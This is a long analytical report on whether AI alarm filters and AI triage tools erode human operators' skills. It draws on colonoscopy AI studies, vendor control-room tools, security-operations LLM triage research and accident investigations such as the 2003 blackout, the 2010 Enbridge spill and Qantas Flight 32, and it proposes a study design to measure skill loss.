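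With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if exposure to it makes doctors perform worse in the unaided comparison group. But a change in the patients would also have lowered both the aided and unaided rates, which is another reason for doubt.

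Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, propose that doctors practise less of what the AI does and turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need without the AI. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

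*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for measuring lasting effects. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
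|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before the AI period to after it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval narrowly excludes a drop in the odds of detection as large as the one in Poland, but it allows for a fall of about five percentage points in the detection rate. The AI had made no detectable difference to their results while it was on. If they mostly ignored it, it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

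The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI but kept no clear benefit afterwards. Three of them did at most 25 examinations in the last phase, so their results are uncertain. The inexperienced doctors were also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. They suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. The two studies could then both be right, but a control-room crew would have little time to recover its skill, because the filter may fail without notice and the crew must cope within minutes.

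A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline in unaided detection over time. It analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, though three years of ordinary experience might explain that.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In a *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues gave the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it. They argued that the cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference, so the gap probably came from differences between the patients. Whoever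 is right, a count of detections can stay high while people miss the most important ones. A test of alarm skills should therefore score which alarms operators put first, not how many they respond to.

Routine performance figures don't show whether people keep their skills when they work with AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at US veterans' hospitals with AI devices and fell slightly at hospitals without them. The study didn't test how well the same doctors worked without the devices. An accompanying editorial warned that the aid might hide gaps in trainees' skills until they had to work without it.

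### How close these cases come to alarm ranking

Research on process operators would be the best guide to how fast they lose skills. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) noted that procedural skills can decline within a few weeks without practice, and listed chemical operators among the groups in which researchers had seen this, so control-room staff are unlikely to be an exception. But following a start-up procedure from memory is a different skill from ranking alarms, so even a precise rate of decline for procedures might not apply to alarm prioritisation.

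The other cases differ from alarm ranking in ways that affect how much skill people would lose and how easily anyone would notice.

| Task | Unaided practice | Feedback | Time pressure | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Casner and colleagues) | None recently | Instruments and charts reveal many errors | High during an approach | Normally two pilots, but the test's co-pilot gave no advice |
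| Flight planning (Volz) | None during the break | The planner can recheck the figures | Low before take-off | Often one person |
| Colonoscopy (Budzyń and colleagues) | Almost half of examinations | Doctors seldom learn what they missed | Moderate | Mainly one doctor's judgement |
| Alarm ranking | Depends on the filter | Patchy, and none for deleted alarms | Low on a calm shift, extreme in a flood | Usually a crew |

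Colonoscopy resembles alarm ranking most in its poor feedback, but the doctor looks for one kind of target, and finding one growth doesn't change the meaning of the next. Operators have to compare alarms whose importance depends on the other alarms and on the state of the plant. The pilots' navigation task is closer to this, since they had to combine several readings and anticipate the next step.

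Teamwork could make a loss of skill less dangerous, because a crew may need only one member who can still rank alarms. But teamwork would also make the loss harder to notice until the last member with that skill retires.

### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study like Pedersen and colleagues' on alarm filters in control rooms or security operations centres. Their before, during and after design would be a good starting point, with an added group that works without the filter throughout.

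A company with many similar plants could install the filter at a randomly chosen half of them and make the rest wait two years. Researchers would test experienced operators at both sets of plants before installation, then after three months, one year and two years. The three-month test would show whether skill falls as quickly as it did in Poland, and the later tests would detect slower losses. Researchers would also compare recruits at the two sets of plants after the same time in the job. Because each test is also practice, some experienced operators should take only the first and last.

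Operators would take the test in a full-mission simulator with the filter off. The researchers would tell them it was off so that trust in the filter would not affect the result. The upsets should include unfamiliar ones and unfold slowly enough to leave time for judgement. Each operator would rank the active alarms alone, and the crew would then agree on a ranking, which would show how far teamwork makes up for individual losses.

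Researchers should repeat the test over the next few days. Operators who recover after a session or two were probably just rusty or unused to the display, while those who need weeks of retraining have lost more of their skill.

A simple score would compare each operator's ranking with one that experts agreed on beforehand. Ten alarms make 45 pairs. If the operator puts 36 pairs in the same order as the experts and nine in the opposite order, the score is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. This statistic, called Kendall's tau, counts a mistake at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, so researchers should also record whether the operator put the cause of the upset among the first three. Given Volz's results, they should measure time taken and mental effort too. At plants with the filter, logs of how often each operator opened the suppressed alarms would help test Casner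 and colleagues' idea that following the software preserves skill.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is 38 operators per group for a loss of 0.65, the average that Arthur and colleagues found after one to three months, and 111 for the loss of 0.38 in the workplace meta-analysis. Using each operator's first score as a baseline could halve these numbers if the scores are stable, but operators at the same plant share training and habits, which raises the numbers again. The simulator experiments on alarms, with six or eight crews, were far too small to detect losses of this size.

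Security operations centres could run a cheaper version because they would not need a model of a whole plant. They keep digital records of past alerts, and investigators have already established whether some of those alerts belonged to real attacks. Researchers could give analysts these records without the software's ranking and compare their choices with the investigators' findings.

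## Alarm filters in use and what operators report

Companies now sell AI tools that predict, rank and explain alarms, and some control rooms use them every day. Reports from suppliers, researchers and surveys cover how widely people use these tools, how much time they save and what worries staff, but none includes a test of how well operators rank alarms after the tool is removed. The field evidence does show which judgements the software takes over in practice and which ones people keep.

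### Refineries and power stations

Honeywell, which makes control systems for refineries and chemical plants, began selling its Experion Operations Assistant in March after trials by Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). The software uses past plant data and live measurements to warn operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. At the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, it ran on a unit that turns the heaviest residue of crude oil into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported that it forecast five potential events there, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of five to ten minutes for the pilots. Neither account gives the number of false forecasts or missed upsets, so operators can't judge from the five successes how far to rely on the software when it gives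 no warning.

Honeywell's 2025 brochure, *Experion Operations Assistant*, describes two displays on the operator's usual console. One shows scheduled work and predicted problems for each part of the plant. When an alarm comes up, the other shows the relevant measurements and the likely effects upstream and downstream. The brochure doesn't mention removing ordinary alarms, so operators can still rank the alarms themselves, but the software has already partly separated causes from consequences.

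Operators see the software's advice only after an expert or senior operator has approved it. This should keep out bad suggestions, but it probably also leaves the software with little advice for events nobody foresaw, when operators most need their own judgement. Approving advice is good practice at prioritising, but the reviewers get that practice instead of the operators at the panel.

Managers get a dashboard that compares operators' performance with standard operations and with the plant's best past results. It is meant to identify training needs, but the scores come from shifts with the assistant running, so they would not show any decline in skill that the assistant makes up for. A plant could learn more from shifts when the assistant is down for maintenance. The brochure describes "skills attrition" as a problem that the software solves by storing the plant's experience.

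Honeywell (2026) went further in June with Experion Cognition, which makes some decisions itself. The petrochemical company Borouge International is trying it out at its Ruwais complex in the United Arab Emirates. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, the software acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions, which helps less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That may be true while the software works, but recruits who leave these decisions to it from the start may never gain the veteran's knowledge. Borouge could test this by putting them in a simulator with the software switched off.

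Emerson, another maker of control systems, describes a lighter design in *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026). The software leaves the existing alarm display unchanged and adds a note to each alarm explaining what is happening, why it matters and what to check first. During an alarm flood, it produces a short summary that names the likely main cause. Operators keep the full list and could form their own view before reading the summary, although few would have time to in a flood. The software also identifies duplicates and alarms that keep switching on and off, and prepares a case for engineers to review. If the engineers remove those alarms, operators lose some practice, but probably not much of value.

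### Water companies

Northumbrian Water supplies 2.7 million customers in northern England and receives thousands of alarms a day in one control centre. Softwire, the company's software developer, reports on its *Northumbrian Water* page that each operator deals with about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, compared with a recommended rate of 30. The two-person team handles more than twice as many alarms as a team of the same size did over 20 years ago.

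At 45 alarms an hour, an operator gets seven or eight every ten minutes, which is below the usual threshold for an alarm flood. At the peak rate, the operator gets 33 in ten minutes. The students in the Center for Operator Performance's experiment did about equally well at every rate up to ten alarms in ten minutes, but worse at 20. If water controllers perform similarly, they need a filter most at peak times and could keep practising on the full list for much of the day. But an hourly average can hide short bursts, and the students had no phone calls to answer.

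Northumbrian Water and Softwire are developing a tool called Smart Alarm Management, which will use machine learning to put the most important alarms first and group those that share a cause. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales, has awarded the project £1.6 million from its innovation fund. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reports that the project started in July 2026. By November the team had finished the technical design and a plan for the AI but was still building the tool.

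The new tool is not yet in use, so operators still work with the existing alarms and cannot yet have lost any skill by relying on it. The water company could test how well its operators rank alarms before the tool arrives. One control room has too few operators for a firm result, but other water companies could run the same test if they adopt the tool.

Southern Water uses AI alerts to find faults such as blocked valves, failing sensors and burst pipes. According to an account in Smart Water Magazine, about 88% of the alerts lead staff to a real problem. That figure doesn't show how many faults the software missed, because 88 correct alerts out of 100 would give the same percentage whether there had been 90 faults or 200.

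### AI triage in security operations centres

Security operations centres have gone furthest in letting AI decide which alerts people see. Software monitors an organisation's computers and networks and raises the alerts. In the first sorting, called triage, a junior analyst investigates each alert, then closes it as harmless or passes it to a senior colleague.

At one large security operations centre, only about one daily alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Faced with so many alerts, some analysts hide whole classes of them, skim the list by severity or rely too much on the scores their tools assign. AI triage often replaces these habits rather than careful judgement of every alert, so analysts may have less skill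 to lose than one would expect from the number of alerts.

Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Many products used to answer analysts' questions and leave the action to them. The market research firm IDC (2026) describes a move to products that act first and notify someone afterwards, including some that close low-risk alerts on their own. Suppliers report high accuracy, but they measure it on their own data and no independent body checks it. Academic research doesn't fill this gap, since Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 main studies they reviewed had tested a system in live operation.

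A language model that triages alerts usually reads each alert, selects what to look up in the centre's records, and may search again before closing the alert or sending it to an analyst. Closing alerts is close to filtering in the strict sense, because analysts have little reason to reopen them. Other systems score each alert but leave them all in the queue, which is a form of dynamic prioritisation.

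Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how many attack alerts such a model misses. They tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a replay of four days of recorded network activity. Of these alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. Across five common ways of organising its investigation, the model missed between 40.4% (91 alerts) and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

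Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. With four of the five methods, the model closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records. An empty result is weak evidence that an alert is harmless, because the model may have searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One method of self-checking corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

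The researchers then designed a system in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This system missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other methods sent 8.5% to 14.0%.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of what a current product misses. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two kinds of scanning. The researchers also tested their design on the same alerts that had revealed the earlier failures, so it may do less well on others. But how the investigation is organised matters a great deal, since the same model missed 3% of attacks in one arrangement and at least 40% in five others.

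An accurate system could be worse for analysts' skills than a poor one. Going by the published figures, the best design would pass on about 230 alerts, only about 12 of them harmless. An analyst who treated every alert as an attack would be right about 95% of the time without using any judgement. They would get almost no practice at recognising harmless alerts, which made up four-fifths of the original list, and would never see the seven attacks the system missed.

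### Analysts who kept the decision

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which AI gathers the evidence and an analyst decides. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a large university's security operations centre during the 14-month study and built an AI assistant called the Companion. It searches the centre's records, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't close an alert or change anything on the network.

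The researchers offered the Companion to experienced analysts for the last four months. Few used it at first, because they would have had to check its written claims themselves. Use rose quickly after the researchers added screenshots of the records behind each claim. Analysts ran 1.4% of the centre's alerts through it in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four.

The study compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports that six analysts filed on 108 alerts. The analysts used at least some of the Companion's text in 98 cases but agreed with its verdict in only 72. They removed its recommended action in 34 cases.

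| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The middle row shows analysts using knowledge that the Companion didn't have. In 15 of the 26 cases they closed as benign, the alert concerned a tool that lets outsiders reach a private computer through an encrypted connection. Such a tool would be suspicious in many companies, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set up these connections on their own devices. The analysts also caught an invented web address in one draft by asking the Companion where the address had come from.

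The top row is harder to interpret. The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which was right if every verdict was correct. But the most serious error an alarm filter can make is to label an attack benign, and the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed that error, because nobody investigated these alerts independently.

The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, and one said this left more time to study each alert in depth. That supports the theory that filters free people's attention for diagnosis, but it is only that analyst's impression. Towards the end, the same analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This shows a strong habit, but the analyst may still have been able to do the work without it.

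All six analysts had worked at the centre for at least six months, so they had learned to triage alerts without the Companion. The researchers gave access only to analysts whom the centre's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the chance that the tool's mistakes would go unnoticed. Most analysts at the centre are students who stay for one or two years. If new recruits had the Companion from their first day, within about two years almost nobody except the full-time staff would have learned the job without it. Researchers could therefore study whether people who start with such a tool fail to learn triage themselves, and could do so much faster than at a power station, where operators may stay for decades.

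Analysts used the Companion voluntarily and may have chosen alerts that they expected it to handle well. The researchers had also built the tool they were assessing. The results are good evidence that experienced people can keep making decisions while AI collects the facts, at least for a few months, but the researchers didn't test the analysts' unaided work before or after the study.

### A forecast that analysts will lose skills

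The research firm Gartner forecasts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of security operations teams by 2030. Pete Shoard, a Gartner analyst, set out the forecast in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025). He expects managers to automate more work to save money, and training to move away from learning on the job.

The reasoning is plausible, but the article gives no measurements or method for arriving at 75%. It also doesn't define how much loss counts as erosion, so it will be hard to say in 2030 whether the forecast was right.

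In Gartner's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D'Hoinne and Shoard predict that a third of senior posts will stay empty for more than a year because automation will remove the junior jobs where people gain experience. People across the profession would then never acquire the skills that senior posts require. A centre that keeps its own analysts in practice could still struggle to replace them if other employers have stopped training beginners.

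### Nurses' worries about AI alarm limits

Hospitals provide direct evidence of what staff fear. Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, surveyed nurses and doctors in two surgical intensive-care units at a Berlin hospital between February and July 2020. Of the 253 people invited, 96 responded (37.9%) and 73 gave consent and finished the questionnaire (28.9%). The analysis also included partial answers, and 51 respondents identified themselves as nurses and 35 as doctors.

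The researchers asked staff what dangers they would see if AI suggested alarm limits for each patient and kept adjusting them. Nurses were significantly more worried than doctors about losing clinical skills (p = 0.03) and control over alarms (p = 0.04). Both differences were medium-sized, at about half a standard deviation.

The nurses as a group clearly agreed that loss of control was a danger. Their answers about loss of skill were less decisive, so the survey shows that they worried more than doctors did, but not that most nurses expected to lose skills. The survey had ten questions about AI, and the researchers don't report correcting for multiple comparisons between nurses and doctors. If the two professions held the same views and the answers were independent, two or more significant differences would still appear by chance about 9% of the time.

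Staff in these units had good reason to regard setting limits as a skill. They typically said they would want an urgent alarm for low blood oxygen at 88% for a patient with chronic lung disease and at 90% to 92% for patients with other conditions. If AI chose the limits, nurses would have less need to consider what is normal for each patient. Most respondents also expected AI to reduce false alarms. But they were answering about an imagined system, so their worries can't show what would happen to their skills.

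AI can't do much harm to people's skills if they ignore it. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 staff in an American heart and chest surgery unit in 2023. The unit had software that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but staff rarely used it. They said it was no better than their own judgement, and one recalled similar alerts at other hospitals arriving hours late.

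Nurses in that unit often checked a worrying reading before they told a doctor, so that false alarms didn't reach the whole team. The nurses were already filtering alarms for the doctors, who could question them about it. If software took over this checking, nurses would be the first to lose practice at it, and doctors might not notice any change until the software made a mistake.

### How nuclear operators shape their own alarms

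Operators of nuclear plants also do some of their own filtering. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, observed operators during normal running at two plants with different control rooms. They found that the hard part of monitoring was picking out the few relevant signs from a background of constant change, much of it meaningless, rather than spotting a faint sign of trouble on a quiet panel.

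Operators adapted the control room to the work in hand by making important information stand out, reducing distractions and creating reminders for themselves. Some of these methods involved alarms. An operator filling a tank to 80%, for example, might temporarily change an alarm's limit to 75% and do other work until it sounded.

To set such an alarm, the operator has to predict how the level will change, decide how much warning they need and judge whether the tank matters more than their other jobs. If an automatic filter set the limits, the operator could stop doing this thinking. The filter could also defeat the operator's purpose by classing the temporary alarm as a nuisance, since it may have no information about why the operator wanted it.

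Operators who silence a nuisance alarm themselves know that it is silent and why, so they can turn it back on when the reason no longer applies, such as at the end of a repair. When software silences the alarm, the panel may look identical, but the operator has to find out what is missing. The next shift learns what is silenced and why only if someone can explain it at the handover.

A filter can still leave operators some practice in prioritising alarms. The security analysts could rewrite the instructions that told the Companion what to check, in what order and how to present the results. They kept a median of 98.2% of its draft text when they used their own instructions, compared with 69.8% when they used the original ones. The analysts who wrote instructions may have been the keenest users, so the difference doesn't prove that control made the drafts more useful. Writing the instructions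 did require them to think about which evidence matters, and a control-room filter that let operators set and remove their own rules would give them similar practice.

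## Accident investigations

Accidents are among the few occasions when outsiders examine, minute by minute, how people judged alarms after their usual help had failed or misled them. None of these three cases involved AI. In 2003, the alarm software at an American electricity company stopped without warning. In July 2010, staff at a pipeline control centre relied on a specialist's reading of their leak alarms. That November, the crew of a damaged airliner faced a long list of alerts that a computer had put in order. No investigator tested how well these people could rank alarms, so their skill can only be inferred from what they did at the time.

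### FirstEnergy, 2003: ninety minutes without an alarm

Operators at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven had too many alarms, but operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had none on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. NERC, the industry body that wrote the North American grid's reliability rules, published its final report on the resulting blackout in July 2004.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
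| 1.31 p.m. | A generating unit shuts down unexpectedly |
| 2.14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm processor locks up in an endless loop |
| 2.54 p.m. | A computer server fails; support staff respond but don't realise the alarms have stopped |
| 3.05 p.m. | The first of three high-voltage lines fails after touching a tree |
| After 3.44 p.m. | Operators begin to suspect the alarm processor |
| 4.06 p.m. | Another line, Sammis–Star, fails, and the blackout becomes difficult or impossible to stop |

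More than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected anything, which left them at most 22 minutes to act. On a typical day, according to NERC, they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time.

The earlier calculation of what an operator can infer from silence assumed that the software was working, but in this case the silence was itself evidence that it wasn't. If "scores" means 40 alarms in 90 minutes, arriving at random, the chance of a 20-minute stretch with no alarms would be about 1 in 7,000. If a filter had removed 90% of the alarms, the chance would have been about 41%, and 20 quiet minutes would have been little evidence of a failure. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common than this, but they would still be much more likely with the filter. Routine alarms that need no action still show operators that the system is running, and a filter that removes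 them removes that evidence. A regular automatic test could replace it, but FirstEnergy had no such check on its alarm processor.

The operators had other evidence. Their displays still worked and would have shown the loss of the first line to anyone who looked for it. Neighbouring companies and MISO, the regional grid coordinator, gave them information about worsening conditions, but they didn't recognise it as a sign of an emergency. NERC thought they would have been more receptive if they had known about the alarm failure. The quiet alarm log probably seemed to contradict what outsiders were telling them.

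The control room also lacked a map board or similar display showing the state of the whole system at a glance. FirstEnergy did not regularly run contingency analysis, a program that works out which lines would overload if another line or generator failed. MISO should have provided a second check, but its model of the grid lacked live data on critical lines and had stopped working properly earlier in the day.

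NERC used the word "cause" only for conditions without which the blackout would not have happened. These included missing information and weak procedures. Support staff had no formal procedure for telling operators that the alarms had failed, and they didn't fully test the alarm processor after restarting the servers. NERC listed poor training separately, as a deficiency that had not directly caused the blackout. FirstEnergy had not adequately prepared its operators for emergencies such as several failures in succession.

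That distinction is debatable. NERC argued that operators who knew about the alarm failure could have found the lost line soon after 3.05 p.m. If so, training operators to be suspicious of a silent alarm log could have had the same effect.

NERC's findings contain no evidence that the operators had lost a skill. They may never have learned to recognise this kind of emergency, and NERC had no earlier test results to compare with their performance. Better judgement alone would not have stopped the blackout from spreading. Cutting off 2,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron after the third line failed could have done so, but FirstEnergy had no effective plan or equipment for this.

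NERC recommended better training for operators and regional coordinators, guidelines for the tools they use in real time, and an audit of every control area within three years.

### Enbridge, 2010: a specialist reads the alarms

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, and staff at the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, didn't find out for more than 17 hours. The pipeline's owner, Enbridge, had plenty of alarms, but everyone else acted on one person's interpretation of them. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

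Enbridge's leak-detection software compared the oil flow that a computer model predicted with the flow that meters measured, and showed an alarm on the operator's screen when the two differed too much. The supervisor on shift, called the shift lead, nearly always passed the alarm to an analyst, who judged whether it was real. The software was known to become unreliable when pressure fell low enough for a bubble of vapour to form in the pipe, a condition called column separation. Analysts therefore treated column separation as a reason to dismiss a leak alarm, but a large leak can also leave a gap in the oil, which the software shows as column separation.

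| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5.58 p.m. | The pipe bursts during a planned shutdown, and several alarms appear |
| 6.03 p.m. | A severe leak alarm appears |
| 6.05 p.m. | The analyst attributes it to column separation; it clears within minutes |
| 26 July, 4.04 a.m. | A new shift restarts the line and pumps for about an hour despite repeated leak alarms |
| 6.35 a.m. | A second analyst calls the alarm "false", and the on-call supervisor approves another try |
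| 7.20 a.m. | The shift restarts the line and pumps for about half an hour |
| 11.17 a.m. | A gas company employee reports oil in a creek |

About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of which staff had pumped into the broken pipe during the two restarts. When the first leak alarm cleared, the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure near Marshall. But the alarm had cleared because the software could no longer detect an imbalance once the shutdown had stopped the flow. The night shift lead said nobody mentioned the alarm at the handover.

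Enbridge had created the analyst's post two years earlier. Before that, an on-call engineer handled leak alarms. An operator with 30 years' experience told investigators that the analysts' role had grown from checking the software and its alarms to determining whether an operator should shut down the line. Operators still formally had the authority to stop it. Under the analysts' flowchart, an analyst who saw signs of vapour was supposed to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision on starting the line to the operator.

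The control room's procedures led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false". The second analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable when column separation was present. His reason implied only that the software could not show whether there was a leak, but his colleagues took him to mean there was no leak. An alarm filter that can only show or hide an alarm also fails to distinguish false alarms from uncertain ones, whereas the security analysts' Companion at least had an "uncertain" category.

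The night operator, who had three and a half years' experience, suspected a leak. During the first restart, he told the operator of the receiving terminal that the line had either drained or was leaking. After the second, he said, "Something about this feels wrong." The terminal operator said he had also raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it.

The flow figures pointed to a leak. By about 5 a.m., 56 minutes after the restart, the night operator was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons. Even if he had averaged half that rate since the restart, more than 60% of the oil would have been missing. Under one of Enbridge's procedures, staff had to treat a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

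Column separation was also an unlikely explanation at Marshall. It usually occurs where a pipeline crosses high ground, and the land around Marshall was fairly flat. Staff had attributed only three earlier leak alarms on this line to column separation, none of them near Marshall. Operators could have checked the height of the route and the alarm history, but they accepted the analysts' explanation instead. The analysts were used to alarms from the whole network, where column separation was common, so they misjudged this section of pipe.

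Enbridge staff had made the same mistake in 1991, when they blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour into a ruptured line in Minnesota. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they couldn't explain abnormal readings within 10 minutes. By 2010, according to one operator, staff had become used to exceeding the limit. On the night of the spill, a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe. Canada's National Energy Board also noted that staff had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and departed from approved procedures.

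An operator on the next shift looked back at the pressure records, noticed the sharp drop at Marshall and told his shift lead. Another shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, reasoning that someone would have noticed a rupture and "we haven't had any phone calls". Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening, but nobody had passed their calls on to Enbridge.

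The NTSB described the analyst as the team's leader in practice, although he had no authority over the operators. The operators could see the alarms and had other evidence of a leak, but they let the analyst decide what the alarms meant. This closely resembles delegating alarm filtering to an AI.

Lost skill explains little of what the operators did. The man at the controls when the pipe burst was requalifying after six months away and might have been out of practice, but his mentor, who had 30 years' experience, also stopped worrying when the alarm cleared, and the next shift made the same mistake. Operators had not been trained to use the leak-detection software, and specialists had interpreted its alarms even before 2008, so the operators more likely never learned that part of the job than forgot it. The night operator's suspicions suggest that he could recognise a leak from pressures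 and volumes, and that deferring to the analyst mattered more than any lack of ability.

The on-call supervisor is a more plausible example of lost skill. He had 20 years' experience in operations, but the NTSB concluded from recorded conversations that he lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst properly. Enbridge retested its operators every three years but not its supervisors, shift leads or analysts. Without an earlier test, nobody can tell whether the supervisor's knowledge had faded or he had never learned enough about the leak software.

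Poor training and weak procedures are much easier to establish. Operators practised responding to leaks on a simulator every year, but the simulator didn't include the leak software's alarms. Operators, analysts and supervisors never trained as a team. The instructions for operators and analysts used different terms and didn't say clearly that staff must rule out a leak first. Missing information played a smaller part than at FirstEnergy, because the pressures and volumes were on the screens all night.

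### Qantas Flight 32, 2010: a crew that checked the list

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its engines. Debris tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires, but the crew landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), reconstructs how the crew dealt with the resulting alerts.

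The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, does much of what a control-room alarm filter does. It sorts alerts into three levels, puts the most important first and displays the procedure for each. It also holds back some alerts during busy phases of flight. Airbus expects pilots to finish one procedure before starting the next, unless a more urgent alert interrupts.

| Minutes after the failure | Event |
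|---|---|
| 0 | The crew hears two bangs, and an engine overheat warning appears |
| 1 | The crew makes an urgency call to air traffic control |
| 9–11 | The pilots open the engine and hydraulic screens to check whether the alerts make sense |
| 17 | The aircraft enters a holding pattern near Singapore |
| 36 | The crew reaches the end of the list and begins to review the aircraft's condition |
| 87 | The aircraft leaves the holding pattern |
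| 106 | The aircraft lands |

Before working through most of the list, the pilots considered how much time they had. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to stay near the airport while they dealt with the alerts rather than return at once. They reviewed that decision frequently. The captain flew with the autopilot on, and the first officer worked through the procedures.

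The crew mostly followed ECAM's order, but they did not assume the alerts were correct. One upcoming warning concerned the yellow hydraulic system. The pilots knew that the two engines on the right wing powered it, but the damage seemed to be on the left, so they wondered whether ECAM itself was faulty. They opened the relevant screens, discussed what they saw and decided that the system was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every alert reflected a real condition. The pilots' doubt was mistaken but reasonable, and they settled it by checking evidence outside the list, which required knowing which engines powered which system.

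The crew departed from the instructions when they reached the fuel alerts. They had started to transfer fuel earlier, as part of the engine failure procedure. When more fuel alerts appeared, they decided not to transfer any more because they didn't know whether the fuel system was intact. They kept the fuel screen open for eight minutes while they worked out what had failed. One pilot walked through the cabin and saw fuel pouring from the left wing.

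Moving fuel is a sensible response to an imbalance if the tanks and pipes are sound. The crew had to recognise that they might not be, which required understanding the procedure's purpose as well as its steps. In later simulator tests, pilots could control the aircraft at every fuel imbalance they tried, with only minor effects on handling. This suggests that it was safe to leave the fuel alone.

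The crew also questioned the output of the program that calculated the landing distance. When they entered the aircraft's maximum landing weight and nine failed systems, the program returned no result because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. They tried again with the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the program showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. The heavier weight gave a shorter distance because the program added a safety margin for every failed system below the maximum weight, but only one margin above it. The pilots also tested the controls by hand before the approach instead of relying on the screens alone.

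Because the pilots were concentrating on the alerts, cabin crew who had seen the damage to the wing got no response when they tried to call the captain. The pilots also acknowledged a message from the airline about the failures but had no time to answer it.

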